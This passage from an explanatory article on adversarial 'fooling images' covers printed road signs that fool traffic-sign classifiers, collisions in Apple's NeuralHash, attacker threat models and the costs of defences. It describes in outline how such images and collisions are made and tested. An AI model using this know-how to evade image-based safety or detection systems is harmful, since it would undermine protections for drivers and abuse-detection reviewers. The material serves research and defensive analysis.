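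Unaltered logos posed little threat to the system. Their confidence was low on average, and their labels changed with the viewing angle, so the program could ignore them. Blank discs received high confidence without any search, but their labels also changed with the angle and the light. The search therefore aimed for a stable label by raising the target's score across many simulated changes of angle, brightness and size. On a computer, the system gave the intended label to 85.7% of the 140 altered logos. Under simulated viewing conditions, the figure was 65.1%.

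For the road test, the researchers printed two examples of each kind that had done well in simulation. They fixed each to a pole and drove towards it at about 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen. The success rate is the share of frames given the intended label, counting only frames in which the detector found a sign.

| Object on the pole | Network used in the search (average of two signs) | A different network (best sign only) |
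|---|---|---|
| Altered logo | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Invented sign | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Real road sign, altered | 92.8% | 96.7% |

The results show that a network can still be confidently wrong when a sign is printed and filmed from a moving car. They are weak evidence of how often an arbitrary design would work, because each row rests on one or two signs selected for their performance. The car also did not act on the labels. A driverless car combines its camera with other sensors. Only the camera can read a sign, but radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or satellite positioning might show that the sign makes no sense where it stands. Sitawarin and colleagues left this for later work.

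In tests on a computer, retraining the network on perturbed road signs reduced the success rate for altered road signs from 54.3% to 2.5%, but 11.4% of the logos and 6.7% of the invented signs still fooled it. The training had covered small changes to real road signs, and the logos and invented signs did not start as real road signs.

In an attack from the same study, the researchers made signs with a ribbed plastic surface that showed one road sign from a driver's height and another from a camera's height. The network correctly read whichever sign faced the camera, so a more accurate classifier would not protect against this attack.

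### Collisions in Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple (2021) described a plan to check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse as people uploaded them to iCloud. The check relied on NeuralHash, a perceptual hash. A perceptual hash turns a picture into a short code that should stay the same when someone resizes, crops or recompresses the picture. A program then compares the code with those of the known images.

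Apple emphasised that NeuralHash "is not an ML classifier". It has no categories or softmax, and it does not estimate whether a new picture shows abuse. A match means only that the picture appears to be a copy of one on the list. But like a classifier, NeuralHash maps many possible images to a much smaller number of outputs. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible 96-bit codes and far more possible photographs, so some different pictures must share a code. The practical question is how hard these pairs, called collisions, are to find.

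The first NeuralHash collision appeared within hours of a GitHub user publishing what seemed to be the system's code, according to Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. Roboflow, a computer-vision software company, reported that the two colliding images were a real picture and an artificial one. When Roboflow ran both through CLIP, the model matched the real picture to words about dogs and the artificial one to words such as "generated".

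Apple told Motherboard that this was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, and that the system did not depend on keeping the function secret. Apple would be alerted to an account only after more than 30 matches. Its servers would then check the pictures with a second, non-public hash, and employees would look at the remaining pictures before reporting anyone.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the collision mattered. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute thought collisions would only let someone annoy Apple's reviewers with "garbage images" until Apple filtered them out.

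The threshold of 30 matches protects very well against chance errors. Apple had found three false matches among 100 million photographs, and assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photographs would contain 0.1 false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the probability of 30 or more is below one in 10⁶². Deliberate collisions are not independent, because someone who can make one can make 30, so the second hash and the reviewers have to protect against them.

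Collisions also occur without anyone designing them. Roboflow found two among the ImageNet pictures: a nail and a ski shared one code, and a hatchet and a nematode worm shared another. The company put the rate at two in 2 trillion pairs, but it counted every pair twice, so the rate is closer to two in a trillion. That rate is for varied photographs. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used only human faces and found several collisions after computing about 65,000 codes. For an ideal 96-bit function, such a search would need about 280 trillion. The search requires no knowledge of how the function works, but it looks for any two faces that collide, which is easier than matching a chosen picture.

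Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. The collisions are therefore evidence about the hash function, but the proposed safeguards were never tested against them in use. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices and that Apple has not disclosed its current purpose.

### What determines the practical risk

A fooling image is useful only to an attacker who can choose the input freely. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by how much freedom they have. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop or reframe the video to get past a copyright filter, but viewers must still be able to watch the fight. A spammer's picture has to carry the advertisement, so an unrecognisable image is useless to both. A thief with a stolen phone can present anything that its sensor can register. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a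 convincing example of an attacker who had to make changes that nobody could see, although most research on perturbed images assumes this constraint. Fooling images are a more realistic kind of attack in this respect.

An attacker may also have an easier option. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Someone who wants cars to see a false speed limit could put up a copy of a real sign. The main advantage of using an unrecognisable image instead is that passers-by would not recognise it as a sign.

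Nguyen and colleagues made the same point about locks, where bystanders might not realise that a person holding up a patch of static was trying to get in. But this helps the attacker only while nobody compares the image with the label. A reviewer who sees static flagged as an abuse image knows that the system is wrong, and a guard who compares a visitor with the photograph that a face recognition system retrieved would notice the same kind of error. Meaningless images are also poorly suited to framing somebody because, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, the victim would have to keep the pictures and upload them to iCloud, and few people would keep unexplained static.

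The harm from a false positive depends on what the system does next. In 2021 Apple announced a feature that used a classifier to warn children about sexually explicit pictures in messages. If the classifier mislabelled a harmless picture as explicit, a child under 13 who continued past two warnings would see the harmless picture, and the parents might receive a notification. The picture would stay on the phone, so the parents could check it. An error that unlocks a phone or makes a car brake may do harm before anyone can check.

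Defences have costs too. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 3 percentage points and raises it on attacked images by 57. If a share p of the inputs comes from attackers, the defence improves overall accuracy only when

57p > 3(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 5%. In a real comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the break-even point for one defence against perturbed images was 7.1%. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly. A bank vault with very few intruders could still justify the defence, because letting one in costs far more than turning away a customer who can try again.

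A second sensor or model helps most when the attacker cannot use it to search for fooling images. Roboflow suggested using CLIP to check NeuralHash matches because fooling both at once would be much harder, though not impossible, since Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that fooled three networks together. Apple's second hash also ran only on its servers, where outsiders could not easily test images against it. For cars, Gilmer and colleagues note that designers have to plan for missing stop signs and for pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts, whether or not anyone attacks the system. A car that handles those cases safely should also be less vulnerable to a fooling image.

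### When a score becomes a target

Gilmer and colleagues see errors under attack as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. The original experiments fit this well, since AlexNet's confidence was informative about photographs but not about images evolved to raise it. The law applies beyond neural networks, and Gilmer and colleagues add that camouflage and disguises deceive human judges too.

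Goodhart's law does not apply to false confidence in inputs that nobody has optimised. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave high confidence scores to random noise, and the road-sign network gave them to blank discs. These scores failed because the inputs were unlike the training data.

A score can remain useful even when images are optimised to raise it. Santurkar and colleagues produced recognisable pictures by optimising the scores of a classifier trained to resist perturbations, and Fort and Whitaker produced them with CLIP by constraining the search.
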